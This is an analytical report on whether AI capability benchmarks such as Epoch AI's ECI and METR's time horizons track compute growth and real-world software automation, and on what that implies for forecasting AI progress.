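This evidence against coupling is weaker than it looks, because companies train models on all the chips they have, including those they bought in earlier years. If quarterly sales doubled each year before 2023 and then grew at the observed rates, and buyers kept every chip, the total stock of computing power would have grown 3.2x in each of 2023 and 2024, and 2.7x in 2025.

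| Series | Earlier growth per year | Later growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| ECI frontier | 6 to 8 points | 14 to 15 points |
| Training compute of record runs | 4.5x (2020 to 2023) | 4x (2023 to 2025) |
| Computing power of newly sold chips | 6x (2023) | 2.5x (since 2024) |
| Stock of chips, under the assumptions above | 3.2x (2023) | 3.2x (2024), 2.7x (2025) |

The two chip series lead to different predictions. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, the elasticity of time horizons to total R&D compute is 0.88. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, a doubling of the time horizon corresponded to about 5 points on the index. If R&D compute followed chip sales, the slowdown would eventually reduce the ECI's growth by 5.6 points a year. If it followed the total stock, the reduction would be only about 1 point a year, which other changes could easily hide.

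Neither series measures what leading developers use. Epoch AI estimates that most of the world's AI compute probably does not go to frontier AI, so a company could increase its share while growth in total supply slowed. None of the available input series shows an acceleration to match the one in abilities, but they do not include the most relevant input, each company's quarterly R&D compute.

### How large the unexplained part is

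We can use Whitfill and colleagues' elasticity of time horizons to effective compute (0.454) to calculate how much algorithms would have had to improve. The table does this for METR's trend over the whole record and for the recent trend, with training compute growing 5x a year in both. Growth rates are yearly changes in natural logarithms, with the equivalent multiples in brackets.

| Step | Whole record | Recent models |
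|---|---|---|
| Doubling time of the time horizon | 196 days | 3.6 months |
| Growth of the time horizon | 1.29 (3.6x) | 2.31 (10x) |
| Growth of effective compute (previous row ÷ 0.454) | 2.85 (17x) | 5.09 (162x) |
| Growth of training compute | 1.61 (5x) | 1.61 (5x) |
| Growth left for algorithms | 1.24 (3.4x) | 3.48 (32x) |

Over the whole record, the remainder of 3.4x is close to most estimates of algorithmic progress. The recent trend leaves a remainder of 32x. If training compute grew 4x or 6x a year instead of 5x, that remainder would be 41x or 27x, so errors in measured compute can't explain why it is so large.

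Progress of 32x a year is inside the wide intervals that Whitfill and colleagues and Anson Ho gave for algorithmic progress, although near the top of both. But the calculation counts every gain beyond those from estimated training compute as algorithmic progress, including gains from longer reasoning at inference and from any training that outside estimates miss.

Two other changes would produce the same trend. If algorithms still improved 3.4x a year, the relevant compute would have to grow 47x a year. Alternatively, the elasticity could have risen from 0.454 to 0.81, so that doubling the time horizon took 2.4 times as much effective compute instead of 4.6 times. A combination of smaller changes seems more likely than any of these extremes.

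### What could have caused it

Epoch AI notes that more reinforcement learning, written reasoning and more compute at inference all arrived within a few months of one another. Their effects are hard to separate because reinforcement learning teaches models to use long chains of thought, which require more inference compute.

Testing models without a written chain of thought (CoT) is one way to isolate part of the effect, and *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* did this on 43 benchmarks. Without CoT, frontier models such as GPT-5.5 could answer, with 50% reliability, questions that take people about three minutes. This time horizon has doubled only about once a year since 2019. At an elasticity of 0.454, that rate requires effective compute to grow 4.6x a year, slightly less than the growth of training compute alone.

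The puzzle therefore seems to come mainly from what models can do when they reason at length, use tools and correct their mistakes. The comparison with METR's trend is loose, because the tasks are different and the elasticity may differ too. The result also doesn't separate the effect of extra inference compute from the effect of better training in how to use it, since a model that hasn't learned to reason well may gain little from generating more text.

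Inference compute is still a real input, though the usual training series leave it out. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that capacity for running AI agents recently grew almost twice as much as computing capacity. This capacity also has to serve more users, so we can't tell from the figure how much more compute each task receives.

The jump when reasoning models arrived cannot explain most of the later progress. By June 2026, their line was about 18 points above the extrapolated non-reasoning line. The jump accounted for 4.7 of those points, and the other 13 or so accumulated over 21 months.

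A one-off change can still raise growth for several years if companies take that long to exploit it. As a hypothetical example, suppose reinforcement learning began at 1% of a company's training compute and its share rose tenfold a year. If total training compute grew 5x a year, compute for reinforcement learning would grow 50x a year. After two years it would make up all of the training compute, and from then on it could grow no faster than the total. Any method that starts with a small share can grow faster than total compute for a time. Progress should slow once that share stops rising, unless developers find another method with similar room to grow.

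A higher elasticity would have a more lasting effect, because each further increase in compute would produce a larger gain. Researchers could look for it by repeating Whitfill and colleagues' Llama and Qwen comparison with reasoning models of different sizes. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, Terra and Sol, for example, scored 156.2, 158.9 and 161.1 on the ECI, but outsiders don't know how much compute each one used, so they can't calculate an elasticity from those scores.

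The benchmarks may also exaggerate the acceleration. *General capability* argues that the simultaneous speed-up in the ECI and time horizons may be a shared measurement artefact rather than separate evidence of the same change. Designers choose tasks that the best models are starting to solve, and developers train for the skills that raise benchmark scores. WeirdML's steady trend is consistent with this, but the test was too weak to provide much evidence. The ECI also assumes that equal point gains represent equal improvements at every level, so an error in that assumption could distort the shape of the trend.

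Reinforcement learning combined with longer reasoning fits the evidence best, because it explains the timing of the jump and the slow progress without chains of thought. It does not fully explain why non-reasoning models also improved quickly during 2024.

### The models of late 2026

If the acceleration was temporary and has ended, models released after Epoch AI fitted its lines should score well below the post-2024 line. No model set a new record between June and the end of August 2026. By then the line had reached 165, and the best score was still Claude Fable 5's 162.5. GPT-6 Astra then scored 166 in September, almost exactly on the line.

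Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November, about 6 points above the trend line's prediction of 168 for 12 November and just inside its 90% interval of 164.5 to 174.1. At 14 points a year, that gap would put the frontier about five months ahead of trend. But Epoch AI calculated this score with its new Bayesian method and the line with the old one, so the line would have to be recalculated to tell how much of the lead is real.

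Heavy use of inference may also have contributed to the acceleration. O'Shei (2026), in *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed*, reports that Fable 5.2 led Artificial Analysis's index of ability, which is different from the ECI, while using almost four times the median number of tokens. It took an average of 45 minutes and $26.54 per task. Comparing models under equal token limits would show how much of that lead remains.

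The faster trend had not ended by November 2026. There is not yet good evidence of a second acceleration, since a single high score from a changed method would not be enough to show one.

A shortage of compute could still slow progress later. Bogaart and colleagues cite an estimate by Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla that the number of tokens the world can serve is growing 3x to 4x a year, while demand grows about 10x. If companies respond by limiting how long their models reason, progress that depends on inference should slow even if training runs keep growing. Comparing performance with and without those limits would help measure how much inference contributes to progress.

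### Growth rates, delays and groups of companies

A test of coupling should compare changes in growth, because levels that rise together produce spurious regressions. For each company i and period t, researchers could fit

growth in ability(i, t) = usual rate(i) + common change(t) + β × growth in compute(i, t − k) + error

This regression has the same form as the one across domains, with companies in place of domains. The change common to all companies now includes the spread of reasoning methods after OpenAI released its first reasoning model, and β measures whether a company improves unusually fast after its own compute grows unusually fast.

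The delay k depends on the type of compute. Gigawatt-scale data centres take about two years to build, but a company can rent existing chips much sooner. The company may also hold a finished model for months before releasing it. Researchers should choose the delay in advance, because testing six delays independently at the 5% level gives a 26% chance of at least one false positive.

Some data for such a panel already exist. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone (Josh You, *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*). OpenAI's spending is growing 3x a year. If both companies get the same amount of compute per dollar and split it between uses the same way, an elasticity of 0.88 predicts that Anthropic's best model should gain about 1.8 ECI points a year on OpenAI's.

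The table compares the best score each company had reached at four dates, using the data behind Epoch AI's trend lines.

| Date | Anthropic | OpenAI | Anthropic's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | 119.5 | 126.2 | −6.7 |
| June 2024 | 130.0 | 128.8 | +1.2 |
| August 2025 | 144.4 | 150.0 | −5.6 |
| June 2026 | 162.5 | 161.7 | +0.8 |

From July 2023 to June 2026, Anthropic gained 7.5 points on OpenAI, somewhat more than the 5.3 the model predicted. From June 2024 to June 2026, it lost 0.4 points, although the model predicted a gain of 3.6. The result depends almost entirely on which company has just released an AI model, so two companies are too few to test the link.

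Adding other laboratories is difficult because outsiders know little about their compute. Epoch AI estimates that Google DeepMind had the equivalent of 1 million to 2.5 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025. This 2.5-fold range is almost as large as a year's growth in compute at some companies. Much of the difficulty is in separating DeepMind's share from the chips Google uses for other products or rents to customers.

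### Chip controls as a natural experiment

A change in compute that companies did not choose would be better evidence, much as wartime orders were for the study of production costs. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained that month. Chinese developers had been using such data centres abroad to access Nvidia chips they could not import.

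If the rule reduces their compute, developers outside China can serve as a comparison group:

effect = (change in growth of Chinese models) − (change in growth of other models)

This calculation, known as difference-in-differences, removes any speed-up or slowdown that affects both groups. For example, if growth fell from 12 to 8 points a year in China and from 14 to 13 elsewhere, the estimated effect would be a loss of 3 points a year.

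The best Chinese score rose from 139.7 for DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 to 157.3 for Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026, or about 12 points a year. Under Whitfill and colleagues' model, if the rule halved the growth of Chinese developers' compute, this rate would first fall by about a quarter and eventually by half. After a year, Chinese models would be roughly 3 to 6 points behind their old trend, whereas they would stay on trend if compute had no effect on ability.

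Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas chips, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times (November 2026). Longer gaps would leave researchers with fewer models to measure, but progress would not necessarily be slower, since each release could be a larger improvement.

The forecasting group Sentinel gives a 73% chance that a Chinese model will have an ECI score of at least 160 by March 2027. Reaching that score would be weak evidence about the rule's effect, because a Chinese model would have reached 160 in October 2026 on the earlier trend, and well before March 2027 even at half that pace. Researchers should measure the full size of any shortfall against a forecast made before the rule.

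The experiment has other weaknesses. The government may issue many licences, and developers may find other ways to use the chips. Chinese chips could replace some of the lost capacity, although Huawei's data centre in Horinger has only 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre. Restrictions on distilling American models could slow Chinese developers at the same time, for reasons unrelated to compute. But if they can still learn from stronger models, their scores may keep rising despite the shortage. Comparing Chinese companies that relied heavily on overseas chips with those that did not would avoid some of these problems, because restrictions on distillation would affect both groups.

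### How small an effect the data could reveal

Epoch AI's two ECI lines are based on 23 record-setting models, enough to detect only a large change in slope. If we treat the models as independent, their scatter around the lines implies a standard error of about 1.3 points a year for the difference between the slopes. A sample of this size would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 3.7 points a year. The observed difference is nearly 8 points a year, well beyond chance if straight lines are appropriate.

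At an elasticity of 0.88, a change of that size would require compute growth to fall from 5x to about 2.8x a year. If algorithms improved at a fixed pace, only the direct effect of training compute would remain. The elasticity would then be 0.454, and compute growth would have to fall to about 1.6x a year. The actual falls required are larger because the models are not independent. OpenAI made ten of the thirteen reasoning models, and each of those probably shares methods and data with the one before it.

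The data contain even less information about what caused the acceleration, because all 23 models provide evidence about the same event. Regressing growth rates on each other would use more of the record, but the twelve quarters of chip data give only eleven growth rates. With eleven independent pairs, a correlation would have to exceed 0.60 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. If overlap between neighbouring quarters left the equivalent of six independent pairs, the threshold would be 0.81.

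A panel of five companies over three years has fifteen observations, but removing each company's usual rate and each year's common change leaves the equivalent of eight. Suppose compute growth varies between companies and years by 0.4 in natural logarithms, and yearly changes in their ECI scores have an error of 3.5 points, much of it from measurement. An elasticity would then have to be about 1.2 to be reliably detectable, but the test requires detecting one of 0.88. Under the same assumptions, that would take about five years of data from five companies, and longer if the compute estimates contain errors.

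Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers report how they allocate compute, and includes Anthropic's own figures. If several companies published quarterly figures for the compute they use for pre-training, reinforcement learning, experiments and inference, researchers could test whether the missing growth came from one of those uses.

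## Whether software automation follows the benchmarks

Data on companies' compute could help explain why AI does better on tests, but would not show whether AI is also taking over more real work. Software automation is the share and length of real software and AI research tasks that AI completes unaided. Forecasters often use METR's time horizon as a guide to software automation, which works only if performance on METR's tasks and performance at work improve together.

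### How METR measures a time horizon

The version of the test that METR used for most of 2026 has 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR measures a model's time horizon in six steps:

1. Skilled professionals attempt each task, usually about four times in all, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times.
2. Where too few people succeed, METR uses an expert's estimate instead. This applies to 29% of the tasks.
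3. METR connects the model to a scaffold, software that lets it use tools, and runs the resulting agent six times on each task.
4. A program scores each run. Reviewers then look for cheating and check that the agent had enough tokens to finish.
5. METR fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the time people needed.
6. METR plots the horizons of record-setting models against their release dates on a logarithmic scale. The slope of a line through the points gives the doubling time.

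The curve in step 5 is the one METR used to compare domains, without the allowance for guessing. If p is the chance of success and t the human time in minutes, it can be written as

ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

where α is the agent's ability and β is the slope. At 50% success the left side is zero, so the 50% time horizon is 2^(α/β). At 80% success the odds are four to one, and the horizon is 2^((α − ln 4)/β). An agent with α = 4.2 and β = 0.6, for example, has a 50% horizon of 128 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 26 minutes, roughly a fifth as long.

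The two horizons are not fully separate measurements because the fitted curve has only two parameters. METR notes that improving on long tasks can flatten the curve and shorten an agent's 80% horizon.

At its 50% horizon, a model can also succeed every time at some tasks and fail every time at others. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying a failed task therefore helps less than a 50% success rate suggests.

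### A faster trend on a changing set of tasks

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) reported that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, among the best models at the time, had a horizon of around 50 minutes. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, released in January 2026, added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53.

| Models included | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, version 1.1 |
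|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The first row barely tests the new tasks, because METR reused the old results for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. In the other rows, part of the faster growth comes from the change in tasks. The time horizon of the March 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5, while GPT-5's rose from 138 minutes to 214. Based on these two models alone, the doubling time was 6.2 months on the old tasks and 4.9 months on the new ones. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

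The two versions also overlap too much to count as independent evidence. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), a reanalysis of METR's public data, found 155 tasks and 1,707 runs in both.

The test was weakest on long tasks. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks in version 1.1 that were eight hours or longer. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted that the best time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, Claude Opus 4.6 already had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) considered that forecast much too conservative but did not take the 12-hour estimate literally, because the model could do nearly all the tasks in the test. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

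The November update added much longer tasks. Kinniment and colleagues found a doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, across the old and new tasks. That is slower growth than the 89-day doubling time from version 1.1 but nearly twice as fast as the trend in the original paper.

### Whether equal jumps mean equal gains

METR's curve assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this by replacing log₂(t) with a flexible function f, which the data could bend:

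ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = α − β × f(log₂(t))

Nguyen and Fithian fitted a flexible curve relating task length to difficulty, using METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI models. The curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere, so a half-hour task was only slightly harder for AI models than a two-minute one. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 therefore took a much smaller gain in ability than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. When Nguyen and Fithian held back some groups of tasks and predicted the results, the flexible curve beat the straight line on all 12 of their measures of accuracy.

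This undermines METR's growth trend less than it might seem. Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability directly, without converting it into minutes. After rescaling, these estimates matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996). METR's chart therefore tracks ability well, even where its numbers are poor estimates of task length. The curves nearly coincide for the strongest models, and Nguyen and Fithian do not challenge the exponential growth.

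For automation, a flat stretch means that a small gain in ability can bring many tasks within reach at once. On a steep stretch, steady gains in ability would produce little change in the length of tasks that agents can finish. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that the roughly straight relationship continues past about 30 hours, where their data end.

The human completion times are another source of error. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis changed doubling times by less than 10%, but accounting for people's failed attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%. ErnestScribbler could not test whether more skilled professionals had worked on the harder tasks. If they had, the recorded times for long tasks would be too short, and METR would be understating both recent horizons and their growth.

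Horizons at 80% success are even less certain. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, estimates that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too high. Moss treats this as a shift in level that has little effect on when future milestones are reached, but also finds that four growth curves fit the past equally well and diverge in the future. The alternative curves in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) instead raise the 80% horizons by up to 100%, and lower recent 50% horizons by up to 35%.

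### Tasks that need judgment

METR's tasks differ from ordinary work in ways that better statistics can't correct. Most of the tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and an answer that a program can check. The people METR times have no background in the project, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new hire or freelancer two hours. Someone who knew the code might need much less time. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when METR assessed the whole result instead of relying on an automatic check.

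In the November update, METR tested judgment more directly. Models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations clearly useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

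Neither task gives quick, reliable feedback, which makes both hard to use for reinforcement learning. If recent progress depends heavily on that kind of training, agents should improve faster on METR's older tasks than on work that needs judgment. The November results don't show whether this is happening, because we can't measure the rate of improvement from a poor result at one date, and earlier models might have done far worse.

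### Constant and growing gaps

A gap between tests and work matters for forecasts mainly if it changes over time. Let the gap be the benchmark horizon divided by the horizon on real work:

log₂(gap) = log₂(benchmark horizon) − log₂(work horizon)

If both horizons double at the same pace, the gap stays constant and amounts to a fixed delay, as it did for computer use. If the benchmark horizon doubles faster, both the gap and the delay grow. The invented figures below show both cases, starting from a 32-fold gap.

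| | Doubling time | Horizon now | Horizon in two years | Gap in two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark tasks | 4 months | 8 hours | 512 hours | – |
| Work, constant gap | 4 months | 15 minutes | 16 hours | 32x |
| Work, growing gap | 8 months | 15 minutes | 2 hours | 256x |

Coupling would produce a constant gap if each percentage rise in the benchmark horizon came with an equal percentage rise at work. A lasting, constant gap is also a simple case of cointegration, so a common cause could explain it just as well. A growing gap rules out this one-for-one link but not a weaker one, since an elasticity of 0.5 would also produce the last row. With a growing gap, however, a forecaster could no longer apply METR's doubling time to real work.

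### Research tasks inside OpenAI

OpenAI has published the most detailed figures on real work. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), it estimated that its agents completed without help 46% of the two- to four-hour research tasks they were given in October, up from 23% in March.

METR's curve can turn these percentages into a rough growth rate. At METR's usual slope of 0.6, a 23% success rate corresponds to tasks 4 times as long as the agent's 50% horizon, and a 46% rate to tasks 1.2 times as long. If a typical task in this group takes three hours, the horizon on OpenAI's work rose from about 45 minutes in March to 2.5 hours in October, doubling every four months, which is close to METR's doubling time of 3.6 months.

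The doubling time depends on the slope, which nobody has published for OpenAI's tasks. It would be 2.7 months with a slope of 0.4 and 6.7 months with a slope of 1. METR's rate lies within that range, so the figures are consistent with a gap that stayed constant or one that grew or shrank moderately.

The tasks may have changed as well. Researchers decide which tasks to give agents, and *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) describes agents handling increasingly complex work. If the two- to four-hour tasks were harder in October than in March, the rise from 23% to 46% understates the improvement. It could also overstate it, since researchers learn which tasks agents do well and may stop assigning the rest.

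Agents' success varies greatly with the kind of work. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models. If the tasks were equally long, this gap would correspond to a 16-fold difference in time horizon on METR's curve. A company's average success rate can therefore rise simply because its researchers delegate more monitoring.

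A shortage of inference compute probably doesn't explain the failures. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, and Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports daily bills of up to $23,000. How well people define a task may matter more. In September, OpenAI said it had an "automated research intern" that could do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A month later, its agents still failed at more than half of the two- to four-hour tasks that researchers gave them.

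### Freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tests a wider range of work by giving AI agents freelance projects that clients had paid for and counting how often evaluators judge the result at least as good as a professional's. The best agent succeeded 2.5% of the time in October 2025. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reports 41.3% for Fable 5.2 at a high effort setting, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

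The rise looks enormous partly because success rates follow an S-shaped curve. Under METR's curve, with the same slope of 0.6, an agent whose time horizon doubled every 3.6 months would have gone from 2.5% to about 17% over the same period. Opus 5.5 and Astra did slightly better, and Fable 5.2 did much better. On this evidence, automation of freelance work has not fallen behind the benchmarks and may have been catching up.

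Human evaluation makes the index a useful check on METR's automatically scored tasks. But its set of projects is fixed, and developers can train their models for similar ones. A freelance project also has a client's brief and a finished product, whereas much of a researcher's work is deciding what to do next. Converting the index's results into horizons is rougher than converting OpenAI's data, because the slope comes from software tasks and success on design or video projects may depend less on their length.

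### Naam's argument

The writer Ramez Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks have badly misled forecasters. Naam thinks automatically scored tests favour "cut and dry" tasks over messy real work, even in computer science.

To measure the difference, Naam compared two kinds of time horizon at 80% success. One came from internal data that OpenAI and Google had published on how agents perform in the companies' own work. Naam estimated the other by converting models' ECI scores into METR horizons, because METR had not measured all of the models directly.

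| Forecast or estimate | Multiple of OpenAI's internal horizon | Multiple of Google's internal horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon from the ECI score of the matching model | 33x | 41x |
| *AI 2027* scenario | 111x | 114x |
| Horizon from the best ECI score on 1 September 2026 | 133x | 177x |

*AI 2027* is a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues in which AI progress soon becomes extremely fast. The last row uses a benchmark horizon of 26.7 hours, which implies internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. That row compares each company's internal results with the best model from any developer. The first row better estimates the gap between tests and work because it uses the same models for both.

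Naam also argues that the gap is growing. Between June and October 2026, OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success rose far more slowly than *AI 2027* or an extrapolation of METR's trend would predict.

The gap is larger at 80% success than at 50%. OpenAI's 80% horizon of 12 minutes is about a twelfth of the 2.5 hours estimated above for 50%, whereas METR's 80% horizon is usually a fifth of its 50% horizon. The 33-fold gap at 80% would therefore shrink to about 13-fold at 50%. The larger drop in OpenAI's horizon suggests that agents at work fail at many short tasks for reasons other than length, such as missing context or unclear instructions.

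### Replies to Naam

Naam lists three objections: that the ECI might not be the ideal measure, that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google, and that some of the internal tasks may be impossible.

Errors in the ECI alone probably can't explain a 33-fold gap. At 5 ECI points per doubling, a 33-fold gap is about 25 points, more than the distance between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. The conversion to 80% horizons is a more serious weakness. If Moss is right that METR's horizons are ten times too high, and the converted horizons contain the same error, the true gap is about threefold. If METR's alternative curves are right instead, the gap could be as large as 66-fold.

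Anthropic's lead also explains little of the gap, because the 33-fold figure compares OpenAI's models with their own benchmark results and would be the same if another company had a better model. Anthropic's agents might have a smaller gap, however, and OpenAI would then be a poor guide to the industry. Naam regrets that Anthropic has released less data and that it required METR to redact the most compelling evidence from a report on how far AI is accelerating Anthropic's research.

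Impossible tasks could matter much more. Suppose 15% of the tasks were impossible as assigned, perhaps because the agent lacked access to a file or the idea behind an experiment was wrong. To reach 80% overall, an agent would have to succeed at 94% of the rest. At a slope of 0.6, this alone would cut the 80% horizon to a fifth of its true length, while the 50% horizon would fall by only a third. Correcting for the impossible tasks would reduce a 33-fold gap to less than sevenfold. If 20% of tasks were impossible, even a perfect agent could not exceed 80%.

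METR gave similar warnings before Naam's article, when it explained its method. It said it expected time horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks, and that an eight-hour horizon would not mean an agent could do a professional's normal eight hours of work. A 33-fold gap is within that range, but it counts against forecasters who treat the benchmark horizon as the length of job an agent can take over, which is the use Naam objects to most.

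### Whether the gap is growing

Under most of these explanations, the gap would stay roughly constant. For instance, if the share of impossible tasks stays at 15%, it shortens the 80% horizon by the same factor every year without changing its growth rate. The same is true of missing context, as long as agents don't get better or worse at coping with it. The gap would keep growing only if something improved test performance faster than performance at work, such as training that concentrates on tasks a program can check.

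Naam's evidence for a growing gap covers only four months. At METR's 3.6-month doubling time, the benchmark horizon would grow about 2.2-fold in that time, so the gap would only roughly double even if OpenAI's internal horizon did not grow. METR gives an error of about that size in either direction for a typical horizon. A change between June and October in the tasks researchers delegated could easily produce as large a difference.

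The longer comparisons don't show the same divergence. OpenAI's success rate on two- to four-hour tasks rose between March and October at about the pace METR's trend implies, and scores on the Remote Labor Index rose faster. Naam could still be right about 80% success. Agents may be getting much better at long tasks while still failing at a minority of short ones. The gap would then grow at 80% success and stay constant at 50%, which would matter a lot to companies that want to leave agents unsupervised.

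The data therefore provide much stronger evidence that the gap is large than that it is growing. Up to late 2026, they are consistent with a work horizon that grows at about the same rate as METR's 50% success horizon, though a moderate difference in growth rates would be hard to detect in so short a record. OpenAI could measure the difference by keeping a fixed sample of its research tasks, including short ones that agents failed, and running each new model on all of them. This would show whether agents were improving at the same work or researchers were giving them different work.

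## What a combined trend implies for forecasts

Analysts can forecast AI abilities by extending the past trend, predicting abilities from inputs such as compute, or modeling how better AI changes those inputs. The three methods agree as long as every growth rate stays constant. Once a rate changes, their forecasts can differ widely, and how much they differ depends on how strongly the trends are coupled.

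### Three forecasting methods

Let H be the time horizon, C training compute and t the number of years from now. A forecast by date extends the time horizon's past growth rate, g:

ln H(t) = ln H(0) + g × t

A forecast from inputs uses the growth of compute, plus a term for improvement from all other sources:

ln H(t) = ln H(0) + e × ln(C(t) ÷ C(0)) + a × t

Here e is the elasticity of the time horizon with respect to compute. With no coupling, e is 0 and a equals g, so the equation becomes the forecast by date. Under full proportionality, a is 0 and all growth comes from compute. If compute has grown at a constant rate c, past data determine only the sum e × c + a, which equals g. Every pair of e and a with this sum fits the past equally well and gives the same forecast as long as compute stays on trend.

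A feedback model also explains why compute grows:

growth rate of C = s + γ × growth rate of H

The term s is growth from outside sources, such as investors' money, and γ measures how much faster compute grows when models improve faster.

### A three-year example

Suppose the best model has a time horizon of 10 hours, training compute grows 5x a year, and time horizons grow 10x a year, about METR's recent rate. Under full proportionality, e must be ln 10 ÷ ln 5, or 1.43. If compute growth drops to 2.5x a year, time horizons will then grow 3.7x a year (2.5^1.43). The table shows the time horizon after three years, ignoring any delay before compute takes effect.

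| Growth in compute | No coupling | Full proportionality | Full proportionality with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5x in all three years | 10,000 hours | 10,000 hours | 10,000 hours |
| 5x for one year, then 2.5x | 10,000 hours | 1,400 hours | 710 hours |
| 2.5x in all three years | 10,000 hours | 510 hours | 190 hours |

The last column assumes that e × γ is 0.25 and that an outside cause, such as a loss of investment, lowers compute growth to 2.5x a year before any feedback. Slower progress brings in less revenue, which lowers compute growth further, to about 2x a year. Feedback therefore makes slowdowns worse, although people usually discuss it as a reason to expect faster progress.

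An elasticity of 1.43 is probably too high, because it is calculated as if compute caused all of the faster progress since 2024. If training compute has only the direct effect that Whitfill and colleagues estimated (0.454) and algorithms keep improving at the same pace, the result in the bottom row is about 3,900 hours.

The forecasts would be hard to tell apart one year after a slowdown. The time horizon would then be 100 hours with no coupling and 37 hours under full proportionality. The difference is less than threefold, and METR's estimates for single models are often uncertain by a factor of two in each direction. By the third year, the difference would be 20-fold.

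### How the methods have performed

The most direct comparison comes from Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*. They sorted 38 models by release date into four groups, fitted each forecasting method to the earlier groups, and tested it on the next one. Some methods predicted a benchmark score directly from compute or release date. Others first predicted a general measure of ability and then converted it into a score. That measure was either Elo, a rating based on which of two models' answers people prefer, or the first principal component of several benchmarks, which explains about 80% of the variation between models. The table gives the typical error for frontier models across six benchmarks, in percentage points.

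| Intermediate step | Forecast from compute | Forecast from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Elo | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| First principal component | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Compute did slightly better when there was no intermediate step, and release date did better in the other two rows. Pimpale and colleagues speculate that release date summarizes both larger training runs and better algorithms well. It would do so only at the frontier, since companies release small models alongside large ones. In a separate test that included every model, compute predicted scores with an error of 10.2 points, compared with 14.6 for release date.

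The test included few frontier models, so the measured errors are themselves uncertain. Like the comparison of Moore's law with Wright's law, it also cannot show which method would do better after a slowdown, because compute grew steadily throughout the period. Forecasters often have to use release date anyway, as Pimpale and colleagues did for their own forecasts, because companies no longer disclose the training compute of most frontier models.

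Forecasts by date depend heavily on which part of the past they extend. In January 2026, the longest measured time horizon was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. The trend since 2019 implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra forecast 24 hours because growth might have sped up, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. By 5 March, after the release of Claude Opus 4.6, Cotra's guess had risen to more than 100 hours. The new model had solved, at least some of the time, 14 of the 19 software tasks that METR estimated would take people longer than eight hours.

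A different starting year would have prevented most of the error. Projecting Opus 4.5's time horizon 13 months ahead at the doubling times in METR's January 2026 update gives about 20 hours with the trend since 2019, 40 hours with the trend since 2023 and just over 100 hours with the trend since 2024. The method is the same in each case, so the fivefold difference comes from the choice of period.

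Cotra also doubts that time horizons mean much beyond a few weeks, because people usually split longer projects into smaller tasks. If agents could split projects well, one that consistently completed 80-hour tasks might make progress on projects of any size. The difference between 510 and 10,000 hours in the three-year example might then matter less than it appears.

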